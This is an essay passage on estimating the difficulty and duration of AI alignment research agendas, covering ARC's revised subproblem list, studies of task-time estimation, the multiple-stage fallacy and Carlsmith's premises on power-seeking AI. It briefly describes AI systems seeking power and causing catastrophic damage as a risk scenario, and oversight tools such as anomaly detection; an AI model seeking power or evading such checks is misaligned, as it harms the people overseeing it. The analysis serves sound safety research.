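The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed the list considerably. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), Mike Winer writes that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from both Hilton's diagram and Matolcsi's critique. He names four ingredients that ARC needs and one that is optional. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, explained some of the changes in a comment on Matolcsi's post.

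| Subproblem | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behavior without running the model | One of two uses for explanations | Necessary, and the focus of current work |
| Finding explanations | Necessary | Necessary; a computer would record structure as training adds it |
| Capacity allocation | A further subproblem | Dropped, except when choosing which facts about the data to learn |
| Empirical regularities | A further subproblem, which included some logical facts | Necessary, under the name of real data; excludes logical facts |
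| Mechanistic anomaly detection | The main approach to ELK | Optional and on the back burner |
| Deciding what to align a system to | Absent | Necessary, and "the most neglected part" |

The first row depends on what ARC means by a mechanistic estimate, which Winer illustrates with a question about whole numbers. Each number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 numbers are checked at random and their scores add up to 40, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the other numbers resemble the ones checked. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that even and odd are about equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore expects the unchecked numbers to add about zero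 to the total, which gives an estimate of 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

If the starting argument were wrong, the estimate could be terrible. ARC is betting that whenever such an argument fails, a further explanation would correct it. It also conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, averaged over networks with random weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, the team moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights to work on the principle.

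The change to empirical regularities mostly set a boundary on what counts as one. In 2024, Hilton's examples included the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. But that value follows from the rules of chess, and Christiano says ARC now expects to explain every fact of this sort. Only facts about data from an unknown source, such as the questions people type into a chatbot, may go unexplained. If ARC fails to explain a model in a purely computational setting, it can no longer attribute the failure to an empirical regularity. Christiano thinks the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

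Success under the new list also depends more on solving every item. The 2024 diagram had two routes to alignment robustness, while Winer's account has one main route with four necessary ingredients. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano likewise divides ARC's most ambitious goals into three parts, which are finding explanations automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real data, and using the explanations to make sufficiently accurate predictions. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its work obsolete, but doesn't publish a probability for each part. His figure is close to the 10–20% that Matolcsi reported, although the list had changed substantially in between. The two figures come from different people, and Christiano's includes a deadline, so they are weak evidence about whether the new list affected anyone's estimate.

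### A missing part

A list can leave out a necessary part and still look complete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published two years earlier on why cars fail to start. College students saw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, and estimated what share of failures each branch caused. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". Some students saw a tree without three of the named branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems".

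| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share if nothing had been overlooked | Part of the missing share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. But the last column, calculated from their figures, shows that the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing share as the students who saw the same tree. Only 16 mechanics saw that tree and 13 saw the full one, so this could be chance, but expertise may help a little.

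In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. Each necessary part of an agenda is a way for it to fail, so a researcher who forgets one will probably be too optimistic, by an amount that depends on how they combine the parts. As in the Stanford experiment on diagnoses, nobody checked the answers against real cases, but the result shows that an "other" category is weak protection against omissions, since everyone had one and used it too little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, traced the effect to availability, the tendency to judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and found that ambiguous categories added to it.

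The person who wrote a list is unlikely to think of the part it is missing, so other people usually have to find it. One reader of Hilton's diagram asked where it covered what counts as generalizing correctly and how a system would learn the way people want it to generalize. The diagram had no item for either. Two years later, Winer put "something to align to" on the list and said that ARC had recently spent very little time on it. A research group could look for such gaps more deliberately by having several people write lists separately and comparing them, though this would still miss any part that nobody in the field has thought of.

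### A hard part under an easy name

A listed subproblem can also have a name that makes it sound smaller than it is. Some of ARC's arguments assumed a "catastrophe detector", a slow but reliable program that determines whether a proposed action would be catastrophic. Matolcsi says ARC used the assumption mostly as an intermediate step and hoped to do without it later. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* complained that alignment researchers often use a term such as "catastrophe detector" or "reward function" to stand in for the question of what people want and what should count as failure, and then reason rigorously about everything else.

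One sign of this problem is that the same item keeps coming up as the answer to questions about other items, as Matolcsi found with empirical regularities. Another is that nobody can say what result would count as a solution, as with MAD. Winer can't begin to explain how MAD would work, and writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Someone who gives MAD a 30% chance of success therefore can't check later whether the forecast was right.

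In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), ARC divided its plan into three steps: define an explanation formally, find explanations for important behaviors, and check whether a particular case of a behavior has the usual explanation. ARC considered all three very difficult, but it had some intuition for why the first and last should be possible, and it expected significant progress over the next six months. The second step seemed the most likely to fail. Christiano still considers finding explanations the riskier of ARC's two main bets, with a "less than 50-50" chance, so the list was useful for identifying a major risk. But ARC has now made the last step, which is essentially mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), a lower priority, and that step seems to have been much harder than the list implied.

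Christiano denies that ARC is playing a "shell game" with empirical regularities, and the new boundary supports his denial on logical facts. The part about real data is still untested. Winer says that part has become a series of bounded technical questions, but that ARC has spent very little time on them. Christiano expects to be able to test it quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do even for the simplest ones.

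### Parts that do not fit together

Researchers may solve every subproblem on a list and find that the solutions don't combine. Matolcsi compared ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some people laying bricks in Liverpool and others planning the road in New York. The first group studied tiny networks, including one that picked out the second-largest number in a list, while the second worked out how to use explanations that did not exist yet. Matolcsi couldn't see how explaining such a tiny network would lead to an explanation that covers only what an advanced AI itself understands, which the plan seemed to need.

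The plan also depends on how companies train their models. ARC wants to build its explanation during training, because it may be impossible to recover the same information from a finished network. Matolcsi worried that a company might keep building on a model it had trained years before. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch, and if the company refused, even a complete set of technical solutions would be of little use.

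Mismatches like these tend to appear late, when somebody tries to combine the parts. An estimator can find some of them earlier by writing next to each arrow what the solved part would provide and what the next part requires. For low probability estimation, the requirement might be to show that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses. A method whose typical error is one in a thousand would be useless for this, even though it would work well on many other problems. One of the objections that worried Hilton most was that very small estimates would be "lost in the noise". If nobody can fill in both sides of an arrow, connecting the two parts is another subproblem to list.

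### Splitting a field without settled concepts

A more basic objection is that nobody can split alignment correctly yet, because the field lacks the right concepts. Vaintrob's criticism of ARC supports this objection. He expects a mature understanding of neural networks to take a complicated form that nobody can guess today. His example is renormalization, a method physicists use to simplify systems with many interacting parts. It grew out of the observation that some very different systems behave alike, and he doubts physicists would have reached it from an ambitious general theory. If he is right, a list of subproblems written before that observation would have left out the most important one. Some alignment agendas, such as John Wentworth's, are largely attempts to find the missing concepts.

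The changes to ARC's list support this objection. Between 2024 and 2026, one subproblem mostly disappeared, another became optional and a new one appeared. If someone had carefully estimated the difficulty of each item in 2024, much of that work would now be obsolete.

But a list can be useful even if it is wrong, because people can use it to find out what they disagree about. When Matolcsi joined ARC, many of its key questions were not written down. Matolcsi volunteered to write them up, but in more than a year there never managed to describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of them. If researchers at the same organization had different plans in mind, their estimates of 10–20% may have been for different things. Once there was a written list, Matolcsi could point to one item as the likely cause of failure, Hilton could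 concede that the item was unavoidable, and Christiano could redefine it. Christiano describes the new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", and thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

An estimate for an agenda should therefore come with a dated copy of the list of subproblems it is based on, since a probability for "ARC's plan" referred to one set of subproblems in 2024 and to another in 2026. The evidence above doesn't show whether Matolcsi or Christiano is closer to the truth.

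## Estimating how long each part will take

An estimator with a list of subproblems can review the list before estimating the total time, which is called unpacking, or estimate each subproblem separately and add up the times. Psychologists have tested both methods on everyday tasks such as shopping and cooking, and software researchers have tested the second on small programming projects. Both methods tend to lengthen estimates. This often, but not always, makes them more accurate, because people usually underestimate how long a task will take.

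### Listing the steps

The best-known evidence comes from five experiments that the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans published in 2004. They asked people how long it would take to finish their Christmas shopping, get ready for a date, format a document or prepare food. Some people first unpacked the task into its parts. Some of the shoppers, for example, listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for. Unpacking led to longer and less biased estimates. Kruger and Evans drew on support theory to explain this, arguing that listing the parts reminds people of some they would have missed. Unpacking should then help less when a task has few parts, and Wiese and colleagues note that Kruger and Evans found this too.

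Later results are mixed. *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) cites six publications in which unpacking generally lengthened estimates and two in which it had no effect. *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (Huang, 2021) randomly assigned online workers to two surveys, one of which had them unpack a to-do list, and found no reliable reduction in the planning fallacy.

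The choice of steps also affects the estimate. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014) asked Italian students how long a whole task would take. For some students, the question mentioned one or two of the steps.

| Task | Step mentioned | Average estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a document (152 students) | None | 8.5 |
| | Adding italics and boldface (quick) | 6.2 |
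| | Adding phonetic characters (slow) | 12.7 |
| Getting ready for a date (101 students) | None | 57.8 |
| | Taking off jogging clothes (early, atypical) | 74.5 |
| | Putting on the chosen clothes (late, atypical) | 48.8 |
| Getting ready for a date (125 other students) | None | 49.3 |
| | Taking a shower (early, typical) | 65.2 |
| | Getting dressed (late, typical) | 58.1 |

The averages for the date give men and women equal weight.

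Students who read about italics and boldface gave shorter estimates for the same work than students who read about no step. In the first date experiment, estimates were longer when the early step was mentioned and shorter when the late step was. Students who listed undressing as an activity allowed about four minutes for it, but estimates were 17 minutes longer when it was mentioned. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people imagine the task from the mentioned step onward and picture what comes before it in less detail. In another experiment, with 67 people in Leeds, those who read about the early step reported picturing the task more fully than those who read about the late one (7.3 versus 5.6 on an 11-point scale).

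An atypical step is one that people don't list separately unprompted. When the researchers mentioned typical steps, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that typical steps have no effect. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Estimates were 16 minutes longer when a shower was mentioned than when nothing was, and 17 minutes longer when the jogging clothes were, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The gap between early and late steps did shrink, from 26 minutes to 7. Since the students only imagined doing these tasks, we can't tell which estimates were the most accurate.

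Wording could have similar effects on estimates for an alignment agenda. A researcher asked how long the agenda will take, "including writing up the results", might give a shorter estimate than one asked to include the wait for a suitable AI system to experiment on.

Whether splitting a task into more steps raises people's time estimates may also depend on why they think the task is uncertain. Carney and Ülkümen, in *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, as with a trivia question, from uncertainty that comes from chance, as with a coin flip. They had 1,150 online workers read an article that presented cooking as either a game of skill or a game of chance, then estimate how long a recipe would take. Some saw the recipe in 5 steps and others saw the same instructions in 15. The longer list led to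 longer estimates only among workers who had read that cooking was a game of chance. Carney and Ülkümen suggest that these workers saw each step as another opportunity for something to go wrong, while the others may have seen more steps as more helpful instructions. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is modest (p = 0.04), and the study didn't measure actual cooking times. But a survey of 303 people about their own upcoming projects found a similar pattern.

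Alignment researchers may disagree in the same way about their own field. A researcher who thinks an agenda mostly needs skill could read a list of 15 subproblems as a useful guide to the work, while one who thinks it mostly needs luck could see 15 possible sources of delay. If so, giving them both the list would push their estimates further apart.

An agenda also extends much further into the future than a recipe. In five studies, Moher (2012, *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*) found that unpacking had less effect on estimates for tasks in the distant future, because people thought about the steps of those tasks more abstractly. Unpacking may therefore help least with an agenda's later subproblems, where researchers are most likely to overlook something.

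### Adding up the steps

Someone who only reads a list of parts can still ignore most of them when estimating the total time. Estimating each part and adding the estimates prevents this, because every part contributes to the total. In 2008, Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt compared the time people set aside for a single task with the total they set aside for its subtasks. The total for the subtasks was larger in all three experiments, a result they called the segmentation effect. Rounding each small estimate up to a convenient number could have caused the effect, but it remained in the third experiment, where people marked their estimates on a time line instead.

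A larger total is an improvement only if the original estimate was too small. *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory* reports that, for a series of office tasks, the sum of the estimates for each part was less biased than the single estimate. But according to Roy and colleagues, Forsyth and Burt found that when people's single estimates were about right, the sums were too long.

Roy and colleagues found a similar gap when people estimated time from memory. They had 381 online participants listen to a song, fill in a questionnaire and listen to a news report, without telling them that questions about time would follow. The participants then estimated how long each part had lasted and, immediately afterward, how long the entire session had lasted. On average, they underestimated the session by about 15% and overestimated the combined length of the parts by about 19%. Their estimates for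 the parts added up to more than their estimate for the session, even though the session also included time between the parts. Neither method was clearly more accurate, because the errors were about the same size.

A likely reason is that people tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that an estimator always guesses 1.5 × T^0.8 months for a task that takes T months. They would estimate 19 months for a 24-month project. If they split it into four six-month parts, they would estimate 6.3 months for each part and 25 months in total. With 12 two-month parts, the total would be 31 months. Under this rule, splitting a project into n equal parts multiplies the estimate by n^0.2, regardless of the project's length. The four-part estimate is close to the true 24 months only because splitting the project into four happens to offset the bias.

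If alignment researchers have a bias like this, the level of detail in a list will affect the estimate. If two researchers agree completely about an agenda, but one divides it into 5 parts and the other into 20, the second total will be about a third larger under the same rule. They could test for this by estimating the agenda at two levels of detail. If the total rises even though the finer list adds no new work, the increase comes from the method.

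### Plans that make people more optimistic

Thinking about a task in more detail can also shorten an estimate. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes another study of Christmas shoppers, in which one group wrote specific plans for where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group only predicted a finishing date, and expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so the planners' predictions were less accurate.

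Kruger and Evans's shoppers also thought about their shopping in detail, but their predictions got longer. This may be because they listed people to buy for, and each name added work, whereas people planning where, when and how to shop imagine the shopping getting done. *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* describes a related experiment with 151 people, in which those in a planning frame of mind predicted shorter times than those weighing the pros and cons of a goal. In a second study of 78 people, the effect appeared only when motivation was low.

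Research proposals often contain both a list of the work, such as "We need a formal definition, a search method and a test on real data," and a plan for success, such as "We will settle the definition by March and then scale up the search." Writing the plan may make the researcher more optimistic.

Asking people to think about what could go wrong has helped in some studies but not in others. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people who want to finish soon find reasons to dismiss the obstacles. Their remedy was backward planning, which starts from the finished task and works back through the steps to the present. In the first of their four experiments, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. on a Saturday and that they had a date at 8 p.m. They wrote down everything they would do to get ready on a timeline divided into half-hour intervals. One group worked backward from 8 p.m., another forward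 from 2 p.m., and a third in any order they liked.

In all four experiments, people who planned backward predicted that they would need longer to finish. In the fourth, which followed people's real projects, their predictions were also less biased. Their answers to other questions suggested that planning backward may have made them pay more attention to interruptions and competing demands. These experiments don't show whether listing steps improves predictions, because all three groups listed their steps and only the order differed. They give some support to deriving an agenda's subproblems from its goal.

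The result seems to conflict with Hadjichristidis and colleagues' finding that mentioning a late step in getting ready for a date made estimates shorter. But they asked how long the preparation would take, while Wiese and colleagues were mainly interested in when people would finish, counting outside delays. Mentioning one late step is also very different from planning an entire afternoon in reverse.

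### Estimates by programmers

Software development resembles research more than shopping does, because the work takes weeks or months and some of it is new each time. Software developers usually call estimating the parts "bottom-up" and estimating the whole "top-down". *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) reports two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long specific software projects and their subtasks would take them.

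The students gave a range of possible times with probabilities attached. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% at either end of these ranges, where about 2% should have fallen. Some estimates were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but nearly all the ranges were much too narrow. Estimating the subtasks didn't help, nor did training in estimation or changing the wording and order of the questions. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits reduced the problem significantly.

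Roy and colleagues later listed these experiments among the studies in which unpacking helped, while Wiese and colleagues listed them among those in which it did not. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) reports that splitting made the estimates more accurate in one of the experiments but not in the other.

Jørgensen also describes a 2002 master's thesis by Kjetil Moløkken on professionals' estimates for web development. Those who estimated the parts were more over-optimistic, and less accurate, than those who estimated the whole. But both groups had chosen their own method. About 90% of people in technical roles estimated the parts, while 75% of those in other roles estimated the whole. Technical staff may have been more optimistic for some other reason, such as imagining how fast they could do the work themselves.

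### Seven teams and two projects

Jørgensen's own study avoided this problem by telling each team which method to use. He paid a large IT consultancy in Norway to provide seven estimation teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers. Every team estimated two real projects that it knew nothing about. Project A had taken 1,340 hours of work, and project B, which was nearly complete at the time, took 766. Teams 1 to 4 split project A into parts and estimated project B as a whole, and teams 5 to 7 did the reverse. To split a project, the teams used the company's standard list of activities, including design, programming, testing and documentation.

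| Project | Method | Teams' estimates (hours) | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,340 hours) | Parts | 1,054; 1,152; 1,496; 1,920 | 1,406 | 23% |
| A (1,340 hours) | Whole | 540; 1,500; 2,200 | 1,413 | 45% |
| B (766 hours) | Parts | 760; 1,070; 1,168 | 999 | 31% |
| B (766 hours) | Whole | 860; 960; 1,344; 1,600 | 1,191* | 55% |

*The text of the paper gives 1,091, but the four estimates in its table average 1,191.

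Splitting roughly halved the average error on both projects. On project A, it did this by reducing scatter. Estimates from both methods averaged about 5% too high, but one team's whole-project estimate was less than half the true figure and another's was far above it. On project B, splitting reduced bias as well as scatter. All four whole-project estimates were too high, and splitting cut the average overestimate from 425 hours to 233.

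Each row has only three or four estimates, so one unusual team could change the result, and Jørgensen deliberately ran no significance tests. The study's setup also favored splitting, because teams had about 90 minutes of discussion when they split a project and about 60 when they estimated it whole, and most participants had no practice at estimating a project whole. The company's original estimates for the two projects, 1,251 and 824 hours, were closer to the actual effort than most of the teams' estimates. The company had also estimated the projects in parts, but its estimators would normally have had more time and could have asked the customer questions.

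A bigger obstacle to applying the result to research is that both methods overestimated the two projects on average. Both projects were smaller than the company's average. When people split a project, they often forget some activities, which lowers the total. Jørgensen points out that this would have made the teams' totals more accurate here. It would make estimates less accurate in a field where people usually underestimate how long their work will take, as alignment researchers probably do.

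#### When a whole estimate was accurate

Two of the seven whole estimates were very good, and both came from teams that recalled more than one similar project. Team 7 recalled three and missed project A by 12%, and Team 3 recalled two and missed project B by 12%. The other five teams either recalled no similar project or recalled one without remembering how many hours it had taken, and their whole estimates were off by an average of 67%. The seven estimates made from parts were off by an average of 26%. Estimating the parts was therefore more accurate than estimating the whole without a close precedent, but less accurate than estimating the whole with one.

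Two teams is a very small sample, and they might have been the best estimators. Team 3 was also accurate when it estimated the parts of project A, with an error of 14%. But team 7 missed project B by 40% when it used the parts, so general skill doesn't easily explain its success.

Precedents were hard to find even in this company, which had completed many similar projects. Teams that estimated the project as a whole spent 19% of their discussion looking for one, and no team found a useful one in the company's database of finished projects. Developers also had trouble comparing the sizes of projects, because they had no standard unit and had to count things like screens and interfaces. Jørgensen concluded that they were poor at adapting their experience of a less similar project, such as one twice as large.

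Teams that split a project spent nearly half their discussion working out what the customer wanted, compared with 31% for teams that estimated the whole. This could be useful even if the estimate doesn't improve. But the teams that split the project rarely mentioned past experience with similar parts. In one exchange, a manager guessed 40 hours for eight screens, and a developer replied that each screen would take a day or two. The manager multiplied 14 hours by eight to get 112 and suggested 100, and the developer agreed. They may have been drawing on long experience, but nobody listening could have checked it. An estimate made from parts can therefore be a set of guesses with no more basis in past projects than a single guess.

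#### Ranges and confidence

Each team also gave a minimum, a maximum and the probability that the true figure would fall between them. The average stated probability was 86%, but only 6 of the 14 ranges, or 43%, contained the true figure. Teams that split a project and teams that didn't were equally overconfident, with three of seven ranges containing the true figure for each method. This agrees with Connolly and Dean's results for students. Splitting may improve the central estimate, but neither study suggests that it helps people judge how wrong that estimate could be.

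Technical knowledge didn't help either. Teams with at least one member who claimed "very much" knowledge of how to do the work gave ranges less than half as wide, relative to the estimate, as those of other teams. Only one in four of these narrower ranges contained the true figure, compared with half of the other teams' ranges. Alignment researchers who know an agenda well may therefore give narrow but inaccurate ranges.

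### Forecasts about AI tools

Developers can also make the same mistake about every task on a list. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers provided 246 real tasks from projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which the tools were allowed. The forecasts implied that AI would reduce working time by 24%, but the developers took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterward they still believed it had reduced their working time by about 20%.

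The slowdown result is out of date because it concerned the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and new participants about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought these figures were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up the most.

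Neither experiment compared whole estimates with decomposed ones. But in the first, the developers were wrong about something that affected every task, and adding up the task estimates can't remove that kind of error. Someone estimating an alignment agenda today has to make a similar assumption about how much AI will speed up each subproblem. If they assume AI will halve the time for each of ten subproblems and it saves only a quarter, their total will be a third too low, however carefully they estimated each one. It is therefore better to estimate the subproblems without any speedup, then apply the assumption about AI once, where other people can see and change it.

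### Research steps without precedents

Jørgensen's teams were estimating familiar work. They might forget an activity or misjudge the work a screen needed, but they knew how to build screens and could be confident of ending with working software. Some alignment work is also familiar, such as the experiments on human judgment in scalable oversight, or the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) tests of a method on a small network. The evidence from software applies fairly directly to parts like these.

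ARC's task of finding explanations automatically is different, because nobody knows how many methods researchers will have to try. Suppose each attempt takes two months and has the same chance of working, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The average time to a solution is four months if that chance is 50%, and 20 months if it is 10%. Splitting an attempt into coding, running and analysis might help a researcher estimate the two months almost perfectly, but the total would still be uncertain by a factor of five, because the researcher wouldn't know whether the chance of success was 10% or 50%.

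The lack of precedents affects estimates of a whole agenda at least as much. In Jørgensen's study, estimates of whole projects were accurate only when a team recalled very similar projects and the hours those had taken. Alignment has few finished agendas to recall, which is a reason to prefer estimating the parts if at least some of them have precedents. If none do, an estimate built from the parts is just as much a guess and takes longer to make.

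In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen recommends estimating the whole and the parts independently. One of his teams shows why independence could matter. Before splitting project B into parts, team 5 briefly discussed its gut feeling that the project would take more than 2,000 hours. Its estimate from the parts was 1,168 hours, about 50% more than the true figure, but both members thought it was too low. The initial figure may have influenced both the estimate and their opinion of it. An alignment group could avoid this by having different people make the two estimates and compare them only at the end.

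Connolly and Dean's results suggest that, for subproblems without precedents, asking for generous upper and lower limits is a better way to get a realistic range than making the list more detailed. A group could also write down an estimate before each experiment and compare it with the time the experiment took. Within a year it might have dozens of these comparisons, enough to learn whether its estimates for this kind of work are usually too low and by how much. But a correction based on finished experiments would not cover the subproblems that nobody has solved, which will probably take longest.

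## Estimating the chance that each part will succeed

Some subproblems may never be solved, however long researchers work on them, so each one needs a probability as well as a duration. If all of them are necessary, the chance of solving every one follows from the chain rule of probability. For three subproblems A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". P(B | A) is the chance that researchers solve B if they have solved A, and the last factor assumes that they have solved both A and B. Someone who estimates the chance of solving each subproblem separately and multiplies the results will get the right answer only if success on one subproblem is no evidence about success on the others.

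### What solving the first part would reveal

Solving one subproblem is usually strong evidence that the others can be solved too. Suppose an agenda has three necessary subproblems, and the estimator can't tell which of two equally likely situations the field is in. In the good situation, the problem is easier than it looks or the researchers are more capable, and each subproblem has a 90% chance of being solved. In the bad one, each has a 10% chance. Each subproblem taken alone therefore has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%.

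But if researchers solve the first subproblem, they are probably in the good situation, and the chance of solving the second rises to 82%. If they solve that too, the chance of solving the third is 89%. The correct chance of solving all three is 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%, almost three times the first answer.

The chances of solving later subproblems can also fall once researchers solve the first. If the first is likely to take eight of the ten years before a deadline, researchers who solve it will probably have little time left for the rest. The solution may also make the next step harder. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might define an explanation so broadly that no computer could search for one efficiently. To estimate the chance of solving the second subproblem, an estimator therefore needs to imagine when and how researchers solved the first.

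### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, from the crowded early campaign to the party convention. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

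In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the article as an example of a general mistake. When he wrote in March 2016, Trump had passed four stages and had two to go. By Silver's figures, Trump should then have had a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him 74%.

Yudkowsky describes three errors. The most important is estimating each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, then multiplying the results. He suspects Silver pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already won several contests. Early success also helped Trump directly. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 he had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favor him. Yudkowsky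 adds that even people who know they should assume earlier success don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

The last error is avoiding high probabilities. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster might have needed to give Trump a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention, which would have sounded overconfident. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% can't give more than 11% to any event split into ten stages, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

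Trump's victory is only weak evidence against Silver's method, because it is a single outcome. His estimate was also too low when he judged the race as a whole. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing, later in the campaign, that Trump's odds were "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent". That is up to ten times his earlier figure, so dividing the race into stages may have made his estimate worse.

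### In defense of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying accurate conditional probabilities gives a correct estimate, however many stages there are. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" can obscure this. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that critics can use the label to dismiss an estimate for having many stages, without finding a mistake in it.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He also wanted cryonics to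 work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he wasn't a skeptic adding stages to lower the estimate.

Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. In his first version, several categories for "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later considered too high. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and then judge the next step as if they had really happened.

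Kaufman supports the method by pointing to companies that estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply those shares together. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly, though he gives no figures. The comparison also makes the method look more reliable than it is for research agendas, because a company can measure each conditional probability by counting how many of the thousands of people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody can make a similar count of how many fields that solved an agenda's first subproblem went on to solve its second.

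Another reader of Yudkowsky's post had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its top forecasters routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages. This is an anecdote, but stronger evidence for or against the practice in yes-or-no forecasts is scarce.

Someone who tries to apply the chain rule properly can still get an answer that is too low. Kaufman's estimates implied about a 3% chance that his freezing and storage would go well. A third reader pointed out that if they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, that would also improve the odds at most of the later stages. Kaufman would have had to think of that reason and then revise his later estimates.

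An estimator may also have to revise their trust in their own judgment. Suppose one researcher gives the first subproblem a 20% chance of being solved and a colleague gives it 80%. If the field solves it, the first researcher should move their estimates for the other subproblems toward the colleague's, even without understanding why the colleague was optimistic. People find this hard even after a real surprise, and when they only imagine the success, they are likely to keep the views that made it seem improbable.

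### When many routes make success look certain

The opposite error occurs when an agenda needs only one of several subproblems to be solved. If there are three possible routes and each has a 50% chance of working, treating them as independent gives an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one works. But if the first route fails, that suggests the field is in the bad situation, which lowers the chance that the second will work. With the good and bad situations described earlier, the chance that at least one route works is only 63.5%. Routes that share a part need a further correction.

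This error may be harder to notice, because people often make it without writing any numbers down. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forecaster warned that several routes to an outcome, each "not-too-improbable", can make the outcome seem highly likely. The same commenter said that better forecasters often split questions into steps, and that they find this a useful correction in geopolitics, where people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

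### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind in AI safety is about the danger from AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, split the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The table gives their median probabilities from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's.

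| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
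| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
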